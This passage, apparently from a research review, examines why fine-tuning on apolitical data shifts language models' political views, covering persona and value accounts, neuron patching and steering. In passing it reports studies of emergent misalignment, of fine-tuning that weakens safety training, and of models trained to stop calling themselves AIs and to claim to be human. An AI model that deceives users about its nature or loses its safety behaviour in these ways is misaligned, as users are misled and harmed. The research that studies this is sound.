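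The method may make some of these changes look more definite than they were, because it shows at most five of the ten possible digits. If a copy chose almost evenly among all ten, tiny differences in probability would decide which five appeared. Their average could then be anything from 2 (for the digits 0 to 4) to 7 (for 5 to 9), although the true average would be about 4.5. The copies probably weren't this uncertain on every question, but where they were, a shift in the average is weak evidence of a new opinion.

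Terry also asked the models to explain unusual ratings, inserting each rating as the model's own previous answer and asking 50 times why it had chosen that number. The original Qwen model then sorted the explanations into categories. For a rating of 1 on gay marriage, the Southern copy's responses included defenses of the number, statements that it should have been a 9, and descriptions of marriage equality as a basic human right. The coastal copy gave incoherent explanations more often, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection" for a 9 on abortion.

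The copies had similar trouble explaining ratings that the original model would also have given, so their difficulty was not limited to defending unusual opinions. The original nearly always gave a coherent justification, typically after a disclaimer that an AI has no personal opinions.

### Learned opinions or lost coherence

Either of Terry's two explanations could account for these results. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to express opinions, since every training example pairs a question about a preference with an unhesitating answer, whereas the original model's usual answer is that it has none. Or fine-tuning may have made the model less coherent, in which case the wider spread of ratings could be mostly noise. Terry also leaves open the possibility that something specific to sports contributed.

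A model that has learned to hold opinions, unlike one producing noise, should give much the same rating when a question is reworded and be able to defend it. The muddled explanations suggest that the ratings are at least partly noise, but Terry used only one wording of each question, so the consistency of the ratings is unknown. Training a third copy on favourite colours or on teams from all over the country would show whether the regional lists mattered.

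More specifically, a model could lose coherence by becoming worse at playing different characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on narrow harmful data can cause this, so that a description of a character has less influence on the model's answers. The researchers test for this by having models answer questionnaires as various personas before and after training. Terry's data were harmless, so they may not have caused the same damage, but the test would be easy to repeat on the trained copies. If the copies could still answer as a liberal or a conservative on request, they would have kept their knowledge of political types, and the team names would not have evoked either one.

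### What the sports result counts against

The result counts against a strong version of the persona account, in which any cue that people associate with a political group is enough to make a model adopt that group's opinions. A weaker version could still be true, because this particular cue might have failed for several reasons.

Team loyalty is an unreliable guide to politics, even within one state. *Do Sports and Politics Mix?* (2020) compared the locations of basketball fans with the 2016 presidential results. A considerable proportion of San Antonio Spurs fans lived in Democratic-voting precincts, while Houston Rockets fans were concentrated in more Republican areas. Both teams are from Texas, so a list of Southern teams mixes Democratic and Republican cues.

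Language models can nevertheless associate teams with politics. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, introduced GPT-3.5 to imaginary users and then made requests that it sometimes refuses. It refused 44% of right-leaning political requests from openly conservative users but 76% of those from openly liberal ones. For left-leaning requests the figures were 68% and 40%. The researchers then introduced fans of every team in the National Football League and calculated how conservatively the model treated each group:

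inferred conservatism = similarity to refusals for conservative users − similarity to refusals for liberal users

Similarity here is the correlation between two patterns of refusals. Across the teams, inferred conservatism correlated at 0.42 with how Republican each team's real fans are. This moderate association may not come entirely from the team name, because GPT-3.5 wrote the fans' several-sentence introductions, which could include other clues such as a home region. Li and colleagues measured what the model inferred about a *user*, and a model that correctly infers a fan's politics might not adopt them when it names a favourite team of its own.

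Terry's lists are also an odd way to suggest a speaker, because nobody has 99 favourite teams, many of them rivals. Together, the answers look more like a poll of a region than the words of one Southerner, and a model could learn them as a set of acceptable answers to one question. Terry did not ask the copies where they lived, what they ate or how they spent their weekends, so it is unclear whether training created a regional persona. If it didn't, the experiment did not test how such a persona affects political answers.

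The value account predicted no difference between the copies, since a team name expresses no priority. Finding no difference gives the account little support, because a failed attempt to create a persona would produce the same result.

### Evolution in the style of Trump

An experiment posted on the forum LessWrong used a much more recognisable speaker, Donald Trump. The researcher took 848 excerpts from *Evolution*, an essay by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite them in the style of Trump's tweets. The rewrites were still about evolution, so only the voice should have changed. The researcher then trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on the rewritten excerpts, another on the originals and a third on an equal mixture of the two.

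To check the rewritten excerpts for political bias, the researcher had GPT-4o-mini label each one on a scale from very left-wing to very right-wing. It labelled almost all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing.

Each copy took the Political Compass Test ten times. The copy trained only on Trump-style text became significantly more authoritarian, and the copy trained on the mixture moved less in the same direction. The post's text doesn't include numbers for either effect. The confidence intervals come from testing the same copies repeatedly, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the researcher trained GPT-4.1 again.

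This is the clearest sign so far that fine-tuning a model on a voice alone can shift its political positions. Mixing in an equal amount of Wallace's own prose weakened the effect but did not remove it.

However, the neutrality check was limited, because GPT-4o-mini assessed text that it had written itself. It also checked only whether the text leaned left or right, while the reported shift was towards authoritarian answers. A passage on natural selection could be neutral between left and right and still express admiration for strength, contempt for losers and a view of every disagreement as a contest. If the rewriting added such attitudes, the training data contained something close to Schwartz's value of power, and the value account could also explain the shift.

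One useful test would be to ask the trained copy about positions that Trump is known for but that do not follow from a taste for strength or order. Import tariffs are a good example, since authoritarian governments have favoured both free trade and protection. If the trained copy also became keener on tariffs, it would be imitating Trump rather than applying a principle. Another test would be to rewrite the same excerpts in the voice of a boxing promoter, who might be just as boastful but has no well-known politics. If training on these caused a similar shift, that would suggest that the boastfulness mattered more than the association with Trump.

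A reader of the post asked whether the effect might instead be subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated text. *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs*, the forum post behind the four-country experiment, summarises the best-known example. Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers seemed to pick up the preference. GPT-4o-mini was playing Trump when it wrote the training text, so it could have passed on more than the visible style. Using another company's model for the rewriting would test this. But the visible style already seems a sufficient explanation, since anyone could recognise it.

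The researcher also suggests that style may help explain why assistants tend to lean left, because developers reward a style that models associate with left-wing authors. Another reader objected that training an assistant to be helpful and agreeable should make it apolitical, and that developers' deliberate decisions about political content are a more likely cause. One experiment with one style can't settle this. Researchers would need to train models on several ordinary styles, including the careful, polite prose of assistants, and compare how each shifts a model's politics.

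### A historical period

A cue can also suggest a time instead of a person. Terry cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, after which it acted as though it belonged to the nineteenth century in general. Terry based the hypothesis about sports teams on results like this.

The effect does not seem to depend on one unusual model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes an automated search for datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The researchers ran the search on Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, then trained five other models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the same datasets. They counted a dataset as transferring to a model if, after training, the model showed the behaviour significantly more often than before. 72% of the datasets transferred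 to all five models. The figure was 85% for the behaviour labelled "nineteenth century" and 55% for one labelled "drunk driving".

These percentages describe datasets that a search had selected because they worked on one model, so they do not show how often an arbitrary cue works. The more surprising datasets also transferred less reliably. Side effects that automated judges could predict from a list of options transferred to all five models 84% of the time, compared with 53% for those that no judge could predict. A politically relevant cue that people find far-fetched may therefore work in one model and fail in another.

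Training a model to act as if it were in the nineteenth century could separate the two accounts rather well, without giving it an explicit political position. Many liberals of that century defended individual freedom but opposed votes for women. A model that imitated one of them should do the same, while a model that had come to value individual freedom should support women's suffrage. The experimenter would have to keep both subjects out of the training text.

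### A model that stops describing itself as an AI

*What am I, if not an AI?*, another forum post, trained two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to stop describing themselves as AIs, without specifying a new identity. The training used about 200 prompts about what the model is. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers, with 60% of each score based on avoiding any self-description as an AI, 20% on being engaging and 20% on being coherent.

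Both models began to describe themselves as people. Mistral became much the same person in most runs, a Catholic American woman, often called Maria and usually an immigrant or the child of immigrants. Llama produced a wider range of people, mostly rural and working-class Americans with outdoor jobs. In answer to a question about an ordinary day, it consistently became a park ranger called Emily. (When the prompt ruled out being human, Mistral claimed to be a house cat.)

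The author then asked the trained models 40 questions, 35 on divisive subjects such as immigration, guns, religion, the environment and labour, and five on plain facts as a control. The original models answered the same questions under the same neutral instruction. GPT-5.4-mini scored each answer from 1 (conservative) to 5 (progressive) and gave it a separate score for certainty. The trained models' answers were more certain than those of the original models in every category, and more progressive on most topics.

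The simplest persona account, in which models adopt the typical politics of their new personas, explains Llama's result poorly, because rural, working-class Americans tend to be more conservative than average, especially on guns. The typical politics of Mistral's persona are less clear, because American Catholics are divided politically. The account could still fit Llama's result if a park ranger called Emily is a more liberal type than her background suggests, but an explanation that flexible would fit almost any result.

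A reader of the post offered a better explanation. Developers train assistants to avoid taking sides, and this training may have hidden a left-leaning tendency in the models. Once the models stopped acting as assistants, they stopped hedging, and the tendency appeared. This fits the general leftward lean that Chen and colleagues found in models they prompted to take a side. It also fits *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which suggests that training ties models only loosely to their usual assistant character.

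The scoring makes this explanation easy to illustrate. If a neutral answer scores 3, then

average score = 3 + share of answers that take a side × (average score of those answers − 3)

Suppose a model's answers average 4 when it takes a side and 3 when it doesn't. If it takes a side 20% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, its overall average rises from 3.2 to 3.9. It appears to have moved well to the left, although none of its positions has changed. The author could check for this by comparing only answers that take a side, or by making the original models choose between two positions. If the gap disappeared, training would have changed the models' willingness to take a side, not their politics.

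Another reader suspected the scoring model. Training rewarded answers that GPT-5.4-mini rated as engaging and coherent, and its scores may favor the way certain people talk. The author agreed that the reward for engagement partly explained why answers read like autobiographies, but reported that without it the models ended up giving flat denials and evasions. GPT-5.4-mini also judged the political answers, so if it tended to rate warm personal stories as progressive, that would have added to the shift.

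More runs would help to separate these explanations, since Llama took on different personas in different runs. If its political answers varied with the persona, the persona would be partly causing the shift. If the answers moved left by the same amount every time, the loss of the assistant's caution would be the more likely cause.

*Consciousness Cluster* studied a related kind of self-description. It found that GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, acquired preferences that had not appeared in its training when it was trained to claim consciousness. The model was still describing an AI, so no human group's opinions were an obvious source for the change. A new self-description can evidently affect other answers without evoking a familiar demographic type.

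### Differences between the cues

The table includes the four-country experiment from *Subliminal Preference Transfer*, because its training data also contained no politics.

| Cue | Model | Training data | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite teams | Qwen2.5-32B | 98 or 99 team names | No split between regions |
| Trump's style | GPT-4.1 | 848 excerpts | More authoritarian |
| Not being an AI | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | About 200 prompts, with scored answers | More progressive on most topics |
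| Ratings by people in four countries | Qwen2.5-0.5B | About 600 pairs of replies per country | No reliable shift to own country's views |

The most plausible difference is how distinctive the speaker is. Trump's style points to one man whose opinions are well known, whereas millions of people with varied politics support Southern teams. The cue was even fainter in the four-country experiment, where *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs* compared 22 features of style in the American and British copies and found that only three differed reliably.

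Some evidence from outside politics supports this. Woodruff, who ran the Trump experiment, also trained GPT-4.1 only on statements of unpopular taste in music, architecture and similar subjects. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* reports that the model then gave misaligned (broadly harmful or hostile) answers 15.9% of the time on a standard set of questions. Woodruff concluded from further comparisons that the unpopularity of the tastes caused the effect. An uncommon taste reveals more about a speaker than a common one, and supporting the local team is very common. But unpopular tastes may also suggest a general wish to offend, so rarity may not be the whole explanation.

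The data differ just as much in richness. A team name is a few words with no tone, while each rewritten excerpt contains whole sentences in the same voice, and each sentence gives the model evidence about the speaker. The number of examples probably matters less, since Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1 with only 200 economics answers, although those had a slant as well as a consistent style.

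Model size may also matter, as it did with the persona prompts in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, and GPT-4.1 is presumably much larger than Qwen2.5-32B. But the nineteenth-century datasets worked on models of a few billion parameters, so a small model can generalise from the right cue. Models also differ in ways that have little to do with size. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models political dilemmas along with either a user's stated opinion or a demographic label. Models that adjusted more to opinions did not necessarily adjust more to labels. A model that readily picks up a partisan argument could therefore be fairly insensitive to hints about identity.

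Training settings are a less likely reason for the failure of the sports cue. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 copies of two small models to adopt habits such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user. Each copy was trained with one of 15 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation). A habit spread more widely to other prompts when the training prompt evoked something close to the model's usual assistant character. The further the prompt was from that character before training, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

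Terry's examples paired an ordinary question with an answer, with no special character in the prompt. By Zhao and colleagues' reasoning, this should have helped the trained habit spread widely. But their experiments concern spread from one prompt to another, and a habit that appears under every prompt may still be limited to one subject. Terry also notes that other settings or a differently structured dataset might have produced a clearer pattern.

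None of these experiments varied one factor while keeping the others fixed, so the ranking above is a judgment from a few very different cases. Researchers could learn more by swapping the datasets, training GPT-4.1 on the team names and Qwen2.5-32B on the Trump-style excerpts. If Qwen became more authoritarian and GPT-4.1 still showed no regional split, the cue would matter more than the model. Researchers could also replace each list of teams with 99 answers from one imaginary fan, covering match days, meals and family trips but no politics. If models trained on a Southern fan and a coastal fan then differed politically, that would suggest the original lists failed because they didn't describe a particular person.

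## What changes inside the model

A right-leaning answer on a topic outside the fine-tuning data looks the same whether a value or a persona produced it. Some researchers have therefore examined models' internal activity as well as their answers. This requires access to the weights, so they have used small open models rather than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.1.

Zhang and colleagues did the most direct study. They trained four such models on IdeoINST, Chen and colleagues' dataset of slanted answers, and then searched the models for the parts responsible for the spillover. The detailed figures below are from their 2025 preprint, and the average reduction in spillover is the same in the version published in 2026.

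### Finding the political neurons

A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens and processes each one through a stack of layers. Every layer includes thousands of units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, for each token. Zhang and colleagues suspected that some neurons influence a model's political answers on every topic, while others influence only one topic. They took these steps with each model:

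1. They trained a left-slanted and a right-slanted copy on each of the six IdeoINST topics.
2. They ran the same text through both copies for a topic and recorded every neuron's activation at each token of the answer.
3. They scored each neuron by how much its activation differed between the two copies.
4. They selected the neurons with the highest scores for each topic, using the top 5% in the main experiment.
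5. They called a neuron "general" if it made the selection for all six topics, and called the rest of each topic's selection "topic-specific".

The score in the third step is a root mean square:

difference score = √(average of (activation in right copy − activation in left copy)²)

A neuron whose activations differ by 1 on one token and by 7 on another scores √((1² + 7²)/2), or 5. Squaring gives large differences more weight than small ones.

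General neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so roughly 87% of the neurons that differed most on one topic also differed most on the other five. Six unrelated selections of 5% would share almost no neurons. The overlap fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the choice of training topic made little difference to the spillover in GPT-3.5.

The two shares add up to 5% because Zhang and colleagues selected 5%, so the total is little evidence of how much of a model is political. The name "topic-specific" is also rather loose, because a neuron that ranks in the top 5% on five topics and just misses it on the sixth counts as topic-specific for each of the five.

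A more serious problem is that the score does not adjust for how much a neuron normally varies. A neuron with large activations on all kinds of text could differ a lot between any two copies of the model, whatever the copies had learned. Researchers could check this by training one copy on formal answers to cooking questions and another on casual answers. If many of the same neurons stood out, those neurons would not be specifically political.

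### Patching the neurons into the original model

A difference in activation doesn't show that a neuron affects the answers, so Zhang and colleagues tested this with activation patching. While the original model wrote an answer, they replaced the activations of the chosen neurons with those from a right-trained copy and changed nothing else.

Patching the general neurons moved Llama-3.1-8B to the right across topics. Patching the topic-specific neurons moved it mainly on the topic they came from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that slight overlap between the topics may explain the small shifts on other topics. They report the same pattern in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B.

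This is good evidence that the selected neurons influence political answers, but not that they do so more than other neurons. The general set is nearly seven times as large as a topic-specific one, so patching it replaces much more of the model's activity. The preprint doesn't report patching an equal number of other neurons for comparison.

Patching may also have partly disrupted the answers. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer left-leaning or right-leaning, with no neutral option, so vague answers could have moved Llama-3.1-8B's score on race and the economy from −0.78 to near zero.

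### Freezing the general neurons

Zhang and colleagues then tried to prevent spillover. They trained right-slanted copies again, but blocked any change to the output weights and biases of the general neurons. They measured the remaining spillover as follows:

spillover = √(average over the five untrained topics of (score after − score before)²)

This measure ignores direction, so a move to the left counts as much as a move to the right. The table shows results averaged over the six training topics.

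| Spillover after right-leaning training | Nothing frozen | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Reduction from freezing general neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 35% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20%. This appears to be an absolute drop on the scale, since spillover fell by about 0.20 in three of the four models. Relative to the original spillover, the reduction was between 33% and 40%. Most of the spillover remained by either measure.

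Freezing random neurons had almost no benefit, so the choice of neurons mattered. The copies still moved to the right on their training topic, and two automatic measures of answer quality hardly changed. The method is therefore a promising way to limit side effects, although its success varied a lot. In Llama-3.1-8B, it halved the spillover from training on crime (from 0.85 to 0.43) but barely reduced the spillover from training on science (from 0.55 to 0.51).

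The spillover may have survived partly because the freezing was incomplete. It fixed what a general neuron passes on when active, but training could still change earlier layers and so make the neuron active more often. Training could also change all the other neurons and the attention layers, which carry information from one part of a text to another.

The results at other thresholds are harder to explain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average spillover depended on how large a share of neurons the researchers selected for each topic before taking the overlap:

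| Share selected for each topic | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover with the general neurons frozen | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Any neuron in the top 5% on all six topics is also in the top 25% on all six, so the largest frozen set contains every neuron in the 5% set, plus many more. If spillover came mainly through the general neurons, freezing them together with others should reduce it at least as much as freezing them alone. Instead, spillover rose back almost to 0.63, the level Zhang and colleagues measured with nothing frozen.

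They explain that a higher threshold separates the general neurons from the topic-specific ones less precisely. That would account for poorer learning on the trained topic, but it is less clear why spillover would return. Perhaps, when fewer neurons could change, the model learned to produce the right-leaning answers in another way that also affected other topics. If so, the general neurons make a broad political shift easier but are not necessary for it.

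### What a shared component could represent

Even if a single left-right component causes most spillover, it could represent either a value or the kind of persona that Graham and colleagues suspect in their own results. Training on IdeoINST alone cannot show which.

Nie and colleagues' value ratings contain no speaker's voice, while the Trump-style text about evolution has a strong voice and few explicit political positions. It would be more informative to train the same open model on each separately and compare which training changes the general neurons found with IdeoINST. The shared component would look more like a persona if only the Trump-style text changed them, and more like a value if only the ratings did.

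Researchers could also patch the general neurons into the original model and ask it about music, food or childhood memories. A change in those answers would be hard to attribute to a political priority.

### Steering by legislators' voting records

Another approach starts with real politicians and their scores on DW-NOMINATE, political scientists' standard measure of where members of the US Congress stand. It uses recorded votes to place members on a scale from about −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), so that those who usually vote together have similar scores. Critics say it reduces ideology to party conflict.

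Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three open models to write as particular lawmakers. They found that a linear formula could predict a lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score from the activity of certain attention heads. The most predictive heads were mostly in the middle layers, which researchers often associate with abstract concepts. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues placed most political neurons in the topmost layers, nearer the final choice of words, so some of these neurons may reflect partisan phrasing. Their published version places them in the middle and later layers.

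The coefficients of such a formula define a direction in the space of possible activations. Tianyi Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used activation steering, as Nie and colleagues did, to push three models along this direction without any fine-tuning:

new activation = old activation + strength × typical variation of that head × direction

A negative strength pushes the model toward the liberal end and a positive one toward the conservative end. The models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

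In the first task, the models judged whether each of 240 policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. Llama-2 labelled more of them conservative when pushed to the left and more of them liberal when pushed to the right. Qwen mostly did the same. This resembles a person who moves left and starts to see the old centre as conservative. Llama-3.1 showed the opposite pattern at four of the five settings, which differed in how many attention heads received the push.

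The effect also appeared when Llama-2 was asked to rewrite the statements neutrally. After the model was pushed to the left, one rewrite included the phrase "systemic oppression". Pushing it to the right made the rewrites more conservative but often less coherent.

Simulated voting changed much less. The prompts asked the models to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump "as a liberal" or "as a conservative". As a liberal, all three models overwhelmingly chose Biden, no matter how strongly they were pushed. As a conservative, Llama-3.1 moved in the expected direction, Qwen barely moved, and Llama-2 chose Biden more often when pushed to the right. Tianyi Zhang concludes that models represent political ideology in several partly separate structures.

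That may be true, but the voting task is weak evidence for it. The prompt named the voter's political side and began the model's reply with words about how "the person" would vote. This makes the task close to a factual question, since even a committed conservative would predict that a liberal would vote for Biden. Zhang's 2026 thesis, which extends the study, suggests that naming a side may fix the model's internal state too firmly for steering to change it. Asking for a vote without naming a side would be a better test.

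The thesis also includes a test relevant to personas, in which Tianyi Zhang applied the direction learned from text to 550 official portraits of members of Congress, using a model that processes both text and images. The average score for a portrait had a correlation of 0.54 with the member's DW-NOMINATE score. Portraits don't include positions on taxes or abortion, so the direction evidently represents more than political principles. The model may have recognised many of the politicians, but that would still mean it links their identities to their politics internally. None of this work involved fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show what partisan training changes.

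### Political structure before fine-tuning

A model may already have most of the structure that partisan fine-tuning uses. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. It uses a direction from *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), which describes how to predict a politician's party from the model's activity on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress.

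Tam gave both versions 84 sentence openings to continue, most of them on political subjects. The raw model produced partisan text, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing. Its continuations described Medicare for All as a disaster and abortion access as a right. It continued an opening about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice. The assistant version produced balanced summaries, and its scores along the partisan direction covered less than a quarter of the raw model's range.

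The raw model behaves as the persona account assumes, since the opening words seem to determine who is speaking. Its scores warrant some caution because the direction came from the assistant version and may not measure partisanship as well in the raw model.

Tam argues that assistant training disconnects the partisan structure from the model's answers without removing it. In earlier experiments, strengthening activity along the same direction usually made the assistant version's answers more partisan, although sometimes they took the wrong side. If a little fine-tuning can restore the connection, that would help explain how a hundred slanted answers about gender shifted Llama-2 on the economy and race. This explanation is a guess, because Tam did not examine politically fine-tuned copies.

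*The Amplifying Mirror* suggests that the structure may also have more than one dimension. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided left and right into four dimensions and looked for separate directions in eight open models. They report that these directions distinguish political concepts that are mixed together on a single left-right scale, and that one can use them to steer a model's statements.

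This could show whether a model trained on free-market economics moves along the economic dimension alone or along all four. If it moved only along the economic dimension, that would suggest the model had learned a narrow value, or only a set of economic opinions. Movement along all four would fit either account.

### Persona vectors

Researchers have developed similar tools for character traits. Runjin Chen and colleagues (not the group that built IdeoINST) introduced "persona vectors" in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and compares a model's activations in two groups of responses:

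persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Researchers can use the vector to steer a model toward or away from the trait, to monitor whether fine-tuning has changed the model's character, and perhaps to reverse an unwanted change. Researchers later made vectors for both ends of each "Big Five" personality dimension and combined them.

Despite the name, a persona vector represents a single trait, not a whole speaker with a nationality, an age and a set of opinions. The method shows that character traits can correspond to directions inside a model, but it has not been shown to explain shifts in political ideology.

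Narrow training may have broad effects because a general change can be easier for a model to learn than a narrow one. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found this in their study of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers becomes harmful more generally. Similarly, a model might learn to "answer like a conservative" more easily than to "answer like a conservative about guns and as before about everything else". Spillover would then be the expected result of partisan training, which might explain why it returned when Zhang and colleagues froze more neurons. But Soligo and colleagues' evidence concerns misalignment, and political positions may behave differently.

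### Measuring a speaker and a principle separately

There appears to be no published test of persona directions on models with political fine-tuning. Such a test would need one direction for a typical conservative speaker and another for a principle, such as limited government. Researchers could then measure how far training moved the model along each:

movement = (average activation after training − average activation before) · direction

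The dot stands for the scalar product, which measures how much of the change lies along the direction. The two directions probably overlap, which makes the measurements hard to interpret. Suppose each direction has length 1 and their scalar product is 0.8. A change of size 1 purely toward the conservative speaker would measure 1.0 on the speaker direction and 0.8 on the principle direction. A change of the same size purely toward the principle would reverse those values. If both measurements were 0.9, they would support both accounts equally.

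There is some evidence that speakers and values overlap in this way. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports how liberal and conservative persona prompts change word associations inside a model. Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" also tended to be closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75), and the same was true of "conservative" under the conservative persona (0.79). The change went beyond these labels, since "collective" was associated with "good", "strong" and "successful" under the liberal persona but hardly at all under the conservative one.

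So a prompt that changes only the speaker can also change what the model associates with being good, which is close to changing its values. If fine-tuning has the same effect, the persona account and the value account may describe two parts of one process. It could still matter whether the persona or the values change first, because a model that acquires its values through a persona should lose them when the persona changes. Researchers could test this by asking a politically fine-tuned model to answer as a different kind of person and checking whether its movement along the principle direction disappears.

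A demographic persona might be easier to detect. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) describes a way to measure how strongly a description of a person activates the parts of a model associated with each political party. Researchers could take the same measurement on a copy trained on bare self-descriptions, with no description in the prompt. If the persona account is right, training will have made one party's associations active by default.

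## Political shifts caused by neutral training data

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* reports that training four models on neutral material, such as film reviews and mathematics problems, changed their political scores about as often as training on political text did. This is a reason to doubt that the slant of the training data causes such shifts. It only makes sense to look for a value or persona behind a shift if the data's slant caused it.

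### Eight datasets and four models

The researchers used four small open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B and Gemma-3-4B. They chose four tasks, each with one neutral and one political dataset, and trained a separate copy of every model on each dataset. Every version of a model then took the Political Compass Test up to 80 times, using each of ten wordings of the question with each of eight combinations of text-generation settings. The researchers discarded any test in which a model failed to answer a question, which left 2,693 results.

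The generation settings made little difference, but fine-tuning significantly affected scores on both axes in every model except Falcon, where it affected only the social axis. The detailed results compare the copies on two axes for 15 pairs of model and task, giving 30 comparisons. At the 5% threshold, neutral data changed the score in 25 comparisons and political data in 21. The researchers conclude that models' scores change whatever the content of the training data.

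Results were similar on the 8 Values test, which has four scales: equality against markets, nation against globe, liberty against authority, and tradition against progress. Neutral data changed the score in 70% of cases, and political data changed it in 81%.

These figures show how often the scores changed, not where they ended up. The neutral and political copies also differed significantly from each other in 25 of the 30 comparisons on the Political Compass Test. For example, training Llama on general conversations changed 51% of its answers, and 72% of those changes were to the right. Training it on American voters' political conversations with language models changed 42% of its answers, and 74% of those changes were to the left. The content of the training data therefore seems to have affected the direction of the shift, at least in Llama.

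The economic scores of Llama and Mistral show a different pattern. The table gives the size of each shift on an axis that runs from −10 to 10:

| Task | Training data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews (neutral) | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Classification | News articles (political) | 2.43 | 3.29 |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers (neutral) | 0.53 | 4.28 |
| Summarisation | Political news (political) | 0.96 | 2.36 |
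| Conversation | General conversations (neutral) | 2.17 | 3.93 |
| Conversation | Conversations with voters (political) | 0.07 | 2.19 |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems (neutral) | 3.20 | not reported |
| Question answering | Political questions (political) | 0.40 | not reported |

All 14 shifts were in the same direction. The published table doesn't show which direction, but the changes in Llama's individual answers suggest it was to the right. A shift of 3 or 4 points after training on mathematics or scientific papers is large, and political slant in the data can't explain it.

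The study doesn't show that slant is irrelevant, because its political datasets had no consistent slant. The news articles, for instance, came from the left, the right and the centre. The researchers also trained only one copy of each model on most datasets. They trained three copies on the scientific papers, but compared the quality of the copies' summaries, not their political scores. Some of the political differences between copies could therefore be due to chance in training.

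### Sensitivity to wording

Training on mathematics problems may change a model's political score because the score was never very stable. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues first showed this instability thoroughly by putting the Political Compass test's 62 statements to GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B with ten nearly identical introductions. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when asked to "state" its opinion. Differences of this kind were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020.

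The models also switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing with about a third of the statements when they wrote free text instead of choosing an option. They never switched the other way.

Later studies confirm that the way a model is tested affects its political scores, but suggest that this effect has limits. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other features. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and asking for free-text reasoning before the choice also changed the results. Most models still leaned towards the libertarian left on average. *MillStone* (2025) cites research in which models, especially those with at least 34 billion parameters, gave consistent value judgments across paraphrases, sometimes more consistent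 than people's. Most models in fine-tuning experiments are much smaller.

Another response is to use a test that depends less on any one phrase. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) replaces the compass statements with thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments.

If researchers ask the same question before and after training, wording alone can't cause a shift, but fine-tuning can change how a model responds to a particular wording. In Gemma and Mistral, the effect of fine-tuning on both axes of the Political Compass Test differed significantly between wordings. Researchers who test only one wording could therefore measure a much larger shift than they would with another.

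### Less hedging or more random answers

Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to take sides. When Röttger and colleagues gave ten models multiple-choice options but did not require a choice, all ten often failed to pick one. In a sample of these responses, 95% stated that the model could not express an opinion. Graham and colleagues cite several studies in which almost any fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, and it may also weaken the tendency to decline to give opinions. That would expose a political lean the model already had, as may have happened with the models that stopped describing themselves as AIs.

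Random answers pull a model's score toward the center. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the test's scoring formula and calculated that a model choosing at random would average zero on both axes. If Llama and Mistral started on the left, as most assistants do, more random answers may explain their shifts on the economic axis.

A model can also ignore the statements without answering randomly. If it always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", it would score about zero on the economic axis but +4.36 on the social axis. Fine-tuning that only taught a model to prefer the first option would make the model look authoritarian.

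To tell a moderate model from one that ignores the content, Debevc and colleagues counted how many of its answers were strong ("strongly agree" or "strongly disagree") and how many pointed left. The following figures are for economic statements:

| Model and prompt | Strong answers | Answers pointing left |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, no persona | 61% | 71% |
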